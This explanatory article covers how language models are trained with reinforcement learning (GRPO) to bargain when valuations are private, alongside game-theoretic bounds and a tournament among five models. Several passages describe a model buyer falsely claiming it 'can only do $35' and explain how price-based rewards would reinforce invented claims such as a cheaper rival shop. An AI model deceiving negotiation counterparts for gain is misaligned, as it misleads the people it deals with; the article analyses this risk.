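# Training language models to bargain when each side's valuation is private

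## The bargaining problem and how a model is trained for it

In bilateral bargaining, one seller and one buyer negotiate a price. When information is private, each side knows the worst price it could accept but has to guess the other's. A large language model can play either part because the game uses only text and numbers. Researchers have recently begun to retrain models for this one game, measuring success by how much money the models make.

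Most of the evidence on that training comes from three studies. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (April 2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family as both buyers and sellers. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a larger Qwen3 model as a buyer only. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen trained a small Qwen3 model as a buyer, as a seller, and in both roles at once.

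### One sale in numbers

A vendor has a one-kilogram bag of white rice that a shopper wants to buy. The vendor can sell the bag on the open market for $1.00, so any lower price is worse than no deal. The shopper can buy the same rice on the open market for $2.00 and has no reason to pay more. This example, from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary.

If a seller will accept no less than $1.00 and a buyer will pay no more than $2.00, those limits are their **reservation prices**. The $1.00 difference is the **gains from trade**, the total value that a deal creates. The price determines how the two sides split that total but doesn't change it. At $1.50, each side gains 50 cents. At $1.80, the seller gains 80 cents and the buyer 20, so the seller's **surplus share** is 80% and the buyer's is 20%. If the buyer's limit is b, the seller's limit is s and the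 price is p, the buyer's share is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's is (p − s)/(b − s).

A buyer whose limit is $2.00 would lose ten cents by agreeing to $2.10 instead of walking away. **Individual rationality** requires that neither the buyer nor the seller accept a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal. A language model can violate this requirement because its limit is only a number in a text it read several messages earlier.

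The **deal rate** is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. Researchers compute the surplus share over completed deals only, so the two figures need to be read together. A seller that takes 80% of the gains but closes only half its sales captures roughly 40% of the available gains. A seller that takes 45% and always closes captures more, but looks much worse by surplus share alone.

If the limits are swapped, the vendor needs at least $2.00 and the shopper will pay at most $1.00. This is a **no-gain scenario**. Any price makes at least one of them worse off (a price of $1.50 hurts both), so the right outcome is no deal. A high deal rate is good in the first kind of sale but bad in this one, so Bergemann and colleagues report the two rates separately.

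### Why private limits make it hard

If the vendor and the shopper knew each other's limits, they would only have to agree on how to split a dollar. Suppose instead that the vendor knows only that the shopper's limit is between $1.00 and $2.60, with every value equally likely, and can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| Asking price | Seller's profit if it sells | Chance of a sale | Average profit |
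|---|---|---|---|
| $1.40 | $0.40 | 75% | $0.30 |
| $1.80 | $0.80 | 50% | $0.40 |
| $2.20 | $1.20 | 25% | $0.30 |

The best single price is $1.80. At that price the vendor turns away half of all possible shoppers, although each of them would pay more than the $1.00 the vendor needs. The shopper whose limit is $2.00 buys at $1.80, but if the vendor guesses too high and asks $2.20, the shopper leaves and $1.00 of value is lost. Asking for more raises the seller's share of each deal but also the chance of no deal. Liu and colleagues call this by its established name, the "negotiator's dilemma". A buyer deciding how little to offer faces the same problem.

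Several rounds of haggling reduce the problem but don't remove it. The vendor can open at $2.20 and come down, but a shopper who expects the price to fall has a reason to refuse $1.80 as well. Early offers also reveal little, because to the buyer and seller they can look much alike whether or not a good deal exists. Bergemann and colleagues give two sample negotiations over the same used laptop. In the first, the buyer's limit is $1,200 and the seller's is $900. The seller opens at $1,400, the buyer answers with $950, and after two more offers they settle at $1,050, a gain of $150 each. In the second, the buyer's limit is $850 and the seller's is $1,100, so no good deal exists, yet the seller opens at $1,300 and the buyer answers with $800.

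In the second sample, the players learn that no price suits both of them by telling the truth. The seller says it cannot go below $1,100, the buyer says it cannot go above $850, and the buyer quits. But a seller whose real limit was $900 could have made the same claim. Since each side knows this, a truthful statement is little more convincing than a bluff, and what two players tell each other can lead them to give up a deal that would have suited both.

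### How a language model plays

A language model continues a text it is given, called the prompt. To stage a negotiation, researchers write a prompt for each side and use software to pass the replies between them. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' set-up, each prompt gives the model its role, a description of the item, a short persona such as a budget-conscious shopper, and its reservation price. The prompt also gives the opponent's reservation price, either exactly or as a range.

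The model's reply has three parts. The first is private reasoning, where the model can work out its next move. The software hides this from the opponent because it may mention the model's limit. The second is a message in ordinary language, which the opponent sees. The third is a formal action with a price.

Liu and colleagues print a sample reply that contains hidden reasoning, a message and a formal action. In the reasoning, the buyer notes a budget of $50 and a seller's offer of $40, and decides to counter with $35. The buyer then tells the seller it "can only do $35" and formally offers to buy at that price. The message is false, because the budget is $50, but the offer is neither true nor false, because it is a commitment that the seller can accept or refuse. The bluff appears in the researchers' own illustration of the format, so it did not come from training.

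The separate channel for offers solves what Bergemann and colleagues call the measurement problem. In free text a buyer might write "I'll give you $1.40", "would you even consider $1.40?", or "I've seen this rice go for $1.40". Only the first is an offer. The second is a hypothetical and the third a reference to the market, and real messages are often less clear. Without a separate channel, a person has to read every transcript and judge whether the parties agreed and at what price, or a second model has to, and it will sometimes get it wrong. If the training score depended on a misreading, the model being trained would learn to write whatever produced it.

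The studies build the channel in different ways. In the environment of Bergemann and colleagues, agents act through *tool calls*, short commands that the software executes. An agent can propose a price, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past market prices, wait for an answer or quit. It can use at most three commands per turn, and the bargaining lasts at most ten rounds. Liu and colleagues use labelled actions instead and allow six rounds. The sides take turns in both of these studies, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues have the buyer and the seller submit prices simultaneously. A deal then occurs as soon as the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and the price is the midpoint, so a bid of $1.60 against an ask of $1.50 produces a sale at $1.55.

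The prompts differ in how much strategic advice they give. Bergemann and colleagues include expert advice, such as opening with an aggressive price (*anchoring*, which sets a reference point for later offers), making smaller and smaller concessions, and leaving when leaving is better. An untrained model that opens aggressively under this prompt may just be following its instructions. Liu and colleagues tell the buyer to spend as little as possible and the seller not to disclose its cost. The template in *Used Car Salesbots?* has no such list of tactics, only an instruction to describe the model's strategy in a few sentences.

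### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It uses them to compute a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further after the model's developer has finished the general training. Researchers fine-tune models in two main ways.

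**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to imitate transcripts of negotiations that somebody considers worth copying. Bergemann and colleagues produced theirs by *self-play*, with one model, DeepSeek-R1, acting as both buyer and seller, and then filtered the results. They split each transcript into one exercise per turn, typically five to ten. Each exercise uses everything said before a turn as the input and the turn itself as the answer. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer.

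Training on demonstration transcripts quickly teaches the model the format and manner of bargaining, but it does not optimize the final price. If the demonstrator conceded too early, the model learns to do the same. Filtering the transcripts removes some bad examples, but the model still has no way to discover a tactic that the demonstrator never used.

**Reinforcement learning** needs no examples. The model plays a complete negotiation, called a *rollout*, and a program scores the result. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring ones less probable. Bargaining suits this method unusually well because the program has both sides' limits and the price, so it can compute each side's share of the surplus exactly, without anyone rating the conversation. The three studies build their scores differently, but each score is based mainly on the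 trained side's share of the surplus.

The model receives a single reward at the end of a negotiation that runs to hundreds of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which moves helped. If the buyer got the rice for $1.20, the cause may have been the low opening bid, a remark about a rival shop, or an opponent who conceded easily. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues use, every token in the rollout receives the same credit, including the greeting. It takes many rollouts to distinguish the moves that help from those that were merely present.

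### Scoring a negotiation against its siblings

A raw score is also hard to interpret alone, because a buyer's share of 30% may be excellent against a stubborn seller but poor against a weak one. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected score from a given position. All three studies instead use Group Relative Policy Optimization (**GRPO**), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. In GRPO, the model plays the same starting position several times, with the same item and limits, and the results of these rollouts are compared with one another. The first two studies use groups of eight rollouts, and the third uses sixteen.

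For rollout i with score r_i, the quantity that drives the training is its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group and std is the standard deviation of their scores. Training raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Take the rice again, with the model as the buyer, a group of four, and the buyer's surplus share as the score.

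| Rollout | Outcome | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deal at $1.40 | 0.60 | +1.34 |
| 2 | deal at $1.60 | 0.40 | +0.45 |
| 3 | deal at $1.80 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| 4 | no deal | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. (Some implementations divide by three instead of four in the variance, which would give ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, points out that this choice affects the estimate.) Rollout 3 saved the buyer 20 cents and stayed within the buyer's limit, but training pushes the model away from it because the same model did better on average from the same position. This steady pressure to beat its own average moves the model towards harder bargaining. The formula also doesn't account for whether the messages are true. If the buyer in rollout 1 got its price by inventing a cheaper shop next door, training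 makes that lie more probable, along with everything else the buyer wrote.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. If three rollouts score 0.50 and the fourth scores 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of about +1.7, more than the best rollout in the table, although the difference is only one cent. The advantage reflects a rollout's standing within its group much more than the money at stake. Miceli-Barone and colleagues go further and replace the scores with their ranks before applying the formula, so that one extreme price cannot dominate a group.

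If all the scores in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group teaches the model almost nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a paper on models that look things up, notes that this holds regardless of how many rollouts were wrong. In bargaining, it would happen when an agent asks for so much that all eight attempts fail. It would also happen when the agent correctly walks away all eight times in a no-gain scenario, if the rest of the score is equal too.

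GRPO has two ways of limiting how much training changes the model. The first, *clipping*, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion (20% in two of the studies) based on one batch of rollouts. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training keeps a frozen copy of that model in memory and subtracts from the objective a multiple of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), on models that answer questions about video, gives the usual reasons for the penalty, which are to stabilise training and limit drift. Bargaining raises a more specific concern, because a score based on price gives no credit for sensible English, and a model might drift into odd phrasing that happens to extract concessions from one particular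 opponent.

The weight on this penalty varies across studies. Bergemann and colleagues use 0.05 for their smaller model and 0.005 for the larger, Miceli-Barone and colleagues use 0.001, and Liu and colleagues use zero. Even a heavy weight would only keep an agent close to the starting model's behavior, including any bluffing.

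## What game theory predicts when values are private

Training on a score pushes an agent to bargain harder, but an agent that bargains too hard loses deals. The best balance depends on how the other side plays, and the other side faces the same problem. In a **Bayesian equilibrium**, each player has a rule for choosing an action based on its reservation price. Given its beliefs about the other's reservation price, neither player could raise its average profit by changing only its own rule.

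The standard example comes from *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983). A buyer and a seller each submit one sealed price, under the same midpoint rule that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use for their language models. Unlike the models, the buyer and seller exchange no messages and have only one round.

In this derivation, v is the buyer's reservation price, c is the seller's, b is the bid and a is the ask. Suppose v and c are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

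### One sealed bid against one sealed ask

If the seller is honest and always asks exactly c, a buyer who bids b trades with probability b. The average ask in those trades is b/2, so the average price is halfway between b/2 and b, which is 3b/4. The buyer's average profit is therefore b(v − 3b/4). Bidding the true value v earns v²/4, while the best bid, 2v/3, earns v²/3. A buyer with a value of 0.9 should therefore bid 0.6. Bidding below v loses the least profitable trades but lowers the price of the rest.

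A seller has the same reason to ask for more than c. Suppose its asks rise in a straight line from a lowest ask A, so that a = A + mc. A bid of b now leads to a trade with probability (b − A)/m, at an average price of (3b + A)/4. The buyer's average profit is

$$\frac{b-A}{m}\left(v-\frac{3b+A}{4}\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = 2v/3 + A/3, which does not depend on the slope m. The same steps for a seller facing bids that reach at most T give a = 2c/3 + T/3.

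The two rules have to fit each other. The lowest ask comes from a seller with c = 0, so A = T/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with v = 1, so T = 2/3 + A/3. The solution is A = 1/4 and T = 3/4, which gives the equilibrium:

$$b = \tfrac{2}{3}v+\tfrac{1}{12},\qquad a=\tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac14$$

For buyers with values below 1/4, the formula gives a bid above the buyer's own value. These bids never lead to a trade, because they are still below 1/4 and no seller asks for less than that. Similarly, the formula gives sellers with costs above 3/4 an ask below their own cost, but no buyer bids enough to trade with them.

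Given these two lines, the players trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the bid is 0.617, the ask is 0.383 and the price is 0.50. With v = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the bid is 0.417 and the ask is 0.45, so the players don't trade and miss a possible gain of 0.2.

To see how much the players lose overall, let x be the gap v − c. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and positive gaps have density 1 − x. The fraction of worthwhile trades that happen, and the fraction of the possible gains that the players realise, are

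$$\frac{\int_{1/4}^{1}(1-x)\,dx}{\int_0^1(1-x)\,dx}=\frac{9}{16},\qquad \frac{\int_{1/4}^{1}x(1-x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx}=\frac{27}{32}$$

So they miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the money, because the trades they miss are the small ones.

A bid in this game makes no claim about the buyer's limit, so nobody says anything untrue. An agent could play this equilibrium perfectly without sending any message besides its bids, or while truthfully telling the other side that it won't reveal its limit. A trained model that opens with a low bid is doing what the theory predicts of any profit-maximising buyer. Bluffing, as in Liu and colleagues' sample reply, is separate from bidding low, and the equilibrium doesn't require it.

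The players would still do better if they could both commit to honest bids. Each would earn 1/12 (0.083) on average, compared with 9/128 (0.070) in equilibrium. But if one side bids honestly, the other has an incentive to misstate its value. For example, a buyer who shades its bid against an honest seller earns 0.111 on average and leaves the seller with 0.037.

People who play this game without talking come close to the prediction. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), people bargained for 50 rounds under these rules, and their individual bids and asks agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

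How much a player shades depends on the pricing rule. *Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games* (Bichler, Kohring and colleagues, 2022) gives the equilibrium for every rule that sets the price at a weighted average of bid and ask. If the buyer's bid alone sets the price, the buyer bids v/2 and the seller asks c. The seller has no reason to exaggerate, because its ask can stop a trade but can't change the price. Under this rule the players realise only 75% of the possible gains, because the buyer shades more heavily.

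### No set of rules recovers every deal

Since the rules affect how honest the players are, some other set of rules might make both of them honest and complete every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none does, under these assumptions:

- The two values are independent, and each player knows only its own.
- Each value has a continuous, positive probability density over some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
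- Both players care only about their average profit in money, so neither is risk-averse.
- All the money the seller receives comes from the buyer.
- Once a player knows its own value, it can expect at least zero profit from taking part.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when v is greater than c. The participation condition is weaker than individual rationality because it allows an occasional losing deal, as long as the player doesn't lose on average. The theorem therefore also covers players who never accept a loss.

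The *revelation principle* lets one proof cover every possible game, including ten rounds of haggling with messages. For any equilibrium of any game, a mediator could privately ask each player for its reservation price and then play the equilibrium strategy for the reported price on that player's behalf. If a player could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by playing as if its value were different, and the original strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every game therefore has the same outcomes as some mechanism with **incentive compatibility**, in which honest reports are a best reply to honest reports, so the proof only needs to show that no such mechanism completes every worthwhile trade.

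For the double auction, Myerson and Satterthwaite's mediator completes the trade if v is at least c + 1/4 and sets the price at (v + c + 0.5)/3. Both players can safely tell the mediator the truth because it already shades their reports the way they would have shaded their own bids.

To see the core of the proof, suppose both values are uniform on 0 to 1. Let P(v) be the probability that a buyer with value v gets the object, and let U(v) be that buyer's average profit. This buyer could imitate one with a slightly lower value w. It would trade just as often and on the same terms, but it values the object more by v − w, so it would earn U(w) + (v − w)P(w). For honesty to be optimal, U(v) must be at least that much. By the same argument, a buyer with value w must not gain by imitating one with value v, so U(v) can be at most U(w) + (v − w)P(v). As w approaches v, these two limits imply that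 the buyer's profit grows with v at the rate P(v).

If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, because that is the probability that the seller's cost is lower. The buyer's expected profit must then be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same argument gives the seller an average of at least 1/6. The two must therefore average at least 1/3 together, but all the worthwhile trades create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

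For other distributions, with F_B and F_S as the probabilities that the buyer's and the seller's value lie below t, the smallest subsidy is

$$\int (1-F_B(t))\,F_S(t)\,dt$$

taken over the range where the two intervals overlap. It is positive whenever they do.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism needs exactly this subsidy. Whenever v is greater than c, the buyer pays c, the seller receives v, and the outsider covers the difference. Neither player's report affects its own price, so both can report honestly, and every worthwhile trade goes through. The outsider pays 1/6 on average, which equals the average value created by trade. Bichler and colleagues say the mechanism is rare in practice partly because it needs outside money.

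Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best that players can do without a subsidy. In the uniform example, the average gap between v and c in completed trades must be at least 1/2. If the players made every worthwhile trade, the average would be only 1/3. The double auction's equilibrium drops all trades with a gap below 1/4, which raises the average to exactly 1/2. So with these values, no equilibrium of any individually rational bargaining game can achieve more than 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains from trade, however many rounds the game has.

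An intermediary that seeks a profit reduces the gains from trade further. If the buyer and the seller can trade only through a broker who keeps the difference between what one pays and the other receives, the broker earns the most by completing only trades in which the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. This rule loses half of the possible gains.

Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest language models leave some gains unrealised. The theorem predicts some loss, but the 84% ceiling is specific to the uniform example, and other distributions of limits have different ceilings. A failed deal between two models could result from rational caution or from bad bargaining by one of them, and the deal rate alone can't show which.

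### When the theorem does not apply

The problem disappears if every possible buyer values the object more than every possible seller does. Suppose that each rice vendor's minimum price is between $1.00 and $1.40, and each shopper's maximum is between $1.60 and $2.00. A fixed price of $1.50 is acceptable to every pair. Neither side can change the price by misstating its limit, so neither has a reason to, and every deal goes through.

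This requires a gap between the two ranges, not just a possible gain for each pair. A buyer who values the item at $1.30 could trade with a seller who values it at $1.20, and a buyer at $1.90 could trade with a seller at $1.80, but no single price suits both pairs. The difficulty therefore remains even in an experiment that uses only pairs with gains from trade.

The assumption of a positive density also matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. The ranges overlap, but the only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 completes it. If every value between each trader's two values has even a small positive density, full efficiency becomes impossible again.

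Players' wealth and attitudes to risk can also change the result. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that a player's utility rises linearly with money. They show that fully efficient trade is possible if the players' utility doesn't respond too strongly to their private information. In a later version, they add that it is also possible if players are risk-averse enough, or if wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay.

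Risk aversion helps in the double auction because a cautious buyer would rather pay a little more than risk losing the sale, so it bids closer to its true value. In the formulas that Bichler and colleagues reproduce, traders whose satisfaction grows as the square root of their profit have a bidding slope of 6/7 instead of 2/3. The buyer's value then has to exceed the seller's cost by only 1/8 for a trade, down from 1/4, and the players realise about 96% of the possible gains. Training a language model on its average surplus doesn't reward this caution, so the risk-neutral case is probably the better first guess for trained agents.

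### How much a seller can take

The theorem limits what two players can realise together, and the same mathematics limits what one can take from the other. In the earlier example, the vendor needs $1.00 and shoppers' limits are equally likely to lie anywhere between $1.00 and $2.60. This time, the shoppers are also assumed to know the vendor's cost. If x is a shopper's position in that range, from 0 at $1.00 to 1 at $2.60, the average possible gain is 1/2 on this scale, or 80 cents.

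Let p(x) be the probability that a shopper at x buys. By the imitation argument, the shopper's profit must grow at the rate p(x), so it is at least the integral of p from 0 to x. The vendor gets what the trade creates minus what the shopper keeps. On average, that is at most

$$\int_0^1\left[x\,p(x)-\int_0^x p(t)\,dt\right]dx=\int_0^1 p(x)(2x-1)\,dx\le\int_{1/2}^{1}(2x-1)\,dx=\frac14$$

The second form follows because selling to a shopper at t raises the profit that the vendor must leave to every shopper above t, who make up 1 − t of the total. The factor 2x − 1 is negative below the halfway point, so the vendor does best by selling only to shoppers in the upper half. The take-it-or-leave-it price of $1.80 from the earlier example does this and earns 40 cents on average. The vendor can therefore take at most half of the possible gains in money. Since the argument covers every game, no sequence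 of offers or invented rival customer can get more from shoppers who reply optimally to the vendor's actual strategy.

Studies of language models usually report surplus share instead of money. An average share gives a deal worth five cents the same weight as a deal worth a dollar, so it has a different ceiling. The following bound is this reference's own calculation and doesn't come from a published source. Count each failed deal as a share of zero. A shopper at x who keeps a profit U(x) leaves the vendor an average share of p(x) − U(x)/x. When U(x) is replaced by the integral of p, each p(t) enters the total for every x above t, with weight 1/x. Those weights add up to −ln t. The vendor's average share is therefore at most

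$$\int_0^1 p(x)\,(1+\ln x)\,dx\le\int_{1/e}^{1}(1+\ln x)\,dx=\Big[x\ln x\Big]_{1/e}^{1}=\frac1e\approx 0.37$$

The factor 1 + ln x is positive only when x is above 1/e, so the vendor should sell to everyone above that point and nobody below it. The matching fixed price is about $1.59. A few prices show how much the measures can differ.

| Fixed price | Deal rate | Vendor's share, completed deals only | Vendor's share, failed deals as zero | Money taken, out of possible gains |
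|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.32 | 80% | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| $1.59 | 63% | 58% | 37% | 47% |
| $1.80 | 50% | 69% | 35% | 50% |
| $2.44 | 10% | 95% | 9% | 18% |

The seller's share over completed deals, which researchers report, can approach 100% as the price rises. It is comparable with the 37% limit only after it is multiplied by the deal rate, and only if buyer values are uniform from the seller's cost upwards and buyers know that cost. Under those conditions, a seller that averages more than 37% over many negotiations is facing buyers who don't reply optimally. They may be accepting prices they could have improved, or believing claims they should have discounted. The same limits apply to a buyer who meets sellers with costs spread evenly below the buyer's value.

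### Equal splits and other reference points

Papers on bargaining models often cite three predictions together, although they answer different questions. The **Nash bargaining solution**, from 1950, assumes that both players know both limits. John Nash listed properties that a reasonable agreement should have and showed that only the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains has them all. For the rice, the product is (2.00 − p)(p − 1.00), which is highest at $1.50. If the players care only about money and get nothing when they fail to agree, they always split the gains equally. Nash's solution doesn't describe the offers and replies that lead to an agreement.

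In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the players take turns making offers for as long as they like, both know what the object is worth to each side, and delay makes a deal worth less to them. Suppose a dollar received one round later is worth d dollars now. If the player making an offer keeps a fraction k, the other must get at least what it could earn by refusing and making its own offer next round, which is worth dk. So 1 − k = dk, and k = 1/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the first player keeps about 53%. As d approaches 1, the split approaches equality. According to 2024 lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, this game has only one equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats, and the players agree at once.

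Language models in these experiments bargain under a fixed limit on the number of rounds, which can change Rubinstein's result a great deal. If both sides know each other's valuations and which round is last, and delay carries no penalty, whoever makes the final offer can demand almost everything. An equal split is therefore not a natural prediction even with full information.

With private limits, the relevant prediction is a Bayesian equilibrium, which differs from an equal split in individual deals. In the double auction, a buyer with v = 0.5 and a seller with c = 0 trade at 1/3, so the seller gets two thirds of the gains. A buyer with v = 1 and a seller with c = 0.5 trade at 2/3, so the seller gets one third. Averaged over all pairs, the two sides earn the same. A model that takes half of the surplus on average might therefore be playing this equilibrium or splitting the surplus equally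 in every deal. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to look at how the price changes with the limits and which small deals fail.

### Why haggling has many equilibria

Even the sealed-bid game has equilibria other than the linear one. In the simplest of these, both players treat some price, say 0.5, as the only possible one. Buyers with values of at least 0.5 bid 0.5 and all others bid 0, while sellers with costs of at most 0.5 ask 0.5 and all others ask 1. Nobody can gain by deviating, because a higher bid raises the price without winning any more profitable trades, a lower bid wins nothing, and the same logic applies in reverse to sellers. The players realise 75% of the possible gains. A price of 0.9 supports an equilibrium in the same way, but the players then realise only 27%. Bichler and colleagues describe families of equilibria, some smooth and some with any number of steps. In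 one family, the realised gains range from nothing up to the 27/32 maximum.

Bargaining over several rounds adds another source of equilibria, because each offer can reveal information about a player's valuation. Suppose the vendor takes any opening bid above $1.20 as a sign that the shopper is rich, and then refuses to lower its price. Every shopper will open at $1.20 or less. Since nobody opens higher, the vendor never sees evidence against its belief. The same belief about bids above $1.40 would produce a different, equally stable equilibrium. In Pęski's general description of this mechanism, players keep to the expected offers because they fear that an unexpected one will give the other side damaging beliefs. According to the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, economists who study alternating offers with private values on both sides need extra criteria to choose among the equilibria,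 and they rarely get clean results.

When values are private, the range of possible bargaining outcomes can be very wide. *Bargaining with incomplete information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2002) surveys games in which only one side has private information. If the possible gains from trade can be arbitrarily small and players can base their behaviour on the whole history of the negotiation, some equilibria involve long delays, and the division of the surplus varies widely between equilibria.

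Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they are free to send and bind nobody. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores cheap talk, because if nobody listens, it doesn't matter what anyone says. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) argued in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* that there can also be equilibria in which it has an effect. A shopper who admits to being keen weakens their position on price but gives the vendor a reason to stay and negotiate. The admission is believable if this tradeoff is worthwhile for a shopper with a high limit but not for one with a low limit.

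Farrell and Rabin report an experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which people who could talk before trading realised more of the gains from trade than Myerson and Satterthwaite's upper limit. They interpret this as evidence that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. The limit applies only to players in equilibrium, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. It shows that two bargainers can earn more together by being honest, even though each could gain by lying. If training removes a model's tendency to be honest, the model may miss deals that two honest players would have made.

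Because a ten-round negotiation with messages has many equilibria, there is no single correct opening bid against which to grade a language model. A researcher can compute the best reply to a particular opponent, or find an equilibrium of a simplified game, but a model that departs from either may still be playing well against the opponents it meets.

### Learning to bargain without language

With so many equilibria, a program that learns by trial and error might not settle on any of them. Bichler and colleagues tested this on the double auction, using two algorithms that handle only numbers. Both train the buyer and the seller at the same time, and each side repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its own profit.

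In the first algorithm, Neural Pseudogradient Ascent, a small neural network turns a player's value into a bid. The algorithm makes random changes to the network, measures the average profit of each changed version over a large batch of simulated auctions, and moves the network towards the more profitable changes. The researchers first trained the buyer's and seller's networks to bid the player's true value, then let them learn for 2,000 steps. In ten runs, the networks reliably reached the linear equilibrium. Against an opponent playing that equilibrium exactly, the learned buyer earned about 0.3% less than the best possible profit, and the learned seller about 0.04% less.

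The other algorithm, Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging, divides the possible values and bids into a grid and learns a probability for each combination. It stayed close to the linear equilibrium when the researchers started it nearby. From random starting points, it settled on equilibria with a few large steps, much like the customary prices described above, and the position of the steps depended on where it started. Against an opponent playing the linear equilibrium, these strategies earned about 4% less than the linear strategy would have.

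Bichler and colleagues found it surprising that neither algorithm cycled, a common failure when several players learn at once. They could prove only that Neural Pseudogradient Ascent converges to the linear equilibrium if both sides use linear strategies, start close enough to that equilibrium, take small steps and measure their profits without error. The condition that would guarantee convergence from any starting point fails even in this restricted game. Still, both algorithms also found good approximate equilibria for bell-shaped distributions of values, where there is no known formula to check them against. In those tests, a player could have gained at most about 3% by deviating from the strategy the first algorithm found, and about 0.1% by deviating from the second's.

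These algorithms learned to shade their bids by optimizing for profit alone, without using language or copying human haggling. The experiments also suggest that an agent's starting point can determine which equilibrium it learns, and a language model starts with patterns from a vast amount of human text.

Training both sides together is important to the result. Bergemann and colleagues instead train their models against one fixed opponent. An agent trained this way can at best learn the best reply to that opponent. Against an honest seller, the best reply is to bid 2v/3. A buyer who uses that rule against a seller playing the linear equilibrium bids 1/12 too low every time and misses trades it should have made.

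## A tournament among five untrained models

Before training any model of their own, Bergemann and colleagues held a tournament among five existing models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. They gave the models instructions but no further training. All five date from 2025 and have since been superseded, so the scores apply only to that generation.

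Each of the five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 listings, 400 with gains from trade and 200 without, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Under the tool-call rules, the seller posted a price and the buyer then made the first counter-offer. The price lookup gave both sides the item's highest and lowest past prices. Offers could include extras, such as a bonus item, but only the price counted toward the score.

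### Where the limits come from

The catalogue holds 2,332 products, of which 1,402 come from Craigslist, an American site for classified advertisements, and 930 from Amazon price histories. For the Amazon products, the high price H and the low price L are the ones on record. A Craigslist advertisement has only a posted price, so the researchers take that as H and half of it as L. They then draw the seller's limit s and the buyer's limit b at random, with every value in these ranges equally likely:

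$$s \in [\,0.6L,\ 0.9L\,],\qquad b \in [\,0.4L,\ H+0.1(H-L)\,]$$

For a used item posted at $100, the seller's limit is between $30 and $45 and the buyer's is between $20 and $105. Across the catalogue, about 65% of such draws leave room for a deal. (The two laptop negotiations quoted earlier don't fit these formulas. The laptop's low price was $800, which would put the seller's limit between $480 and $720 instead of at $900 or $1,100, so they are probably illustrations and not games from the tournament.)

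These ranges give the buyer an information advantage, because the seller's limit lies in a narrow band while the buyer's could be almost anywhere up to slightly above the highest past price. A buyer that had worked out the formula would know that no seller of the $100 item needs more than $45. By this reference's own calculation, if that buyer could make $45 a credible final offer, it would complete 89% of the worthwhile deals and keep about 75% of the gains from those deals. The buyers in the tournament did much worse.

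### Who got how much

The figures below cover only the listings with gains from trade and average each model's results over its five opponents. The surplus shares count only completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% |
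| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

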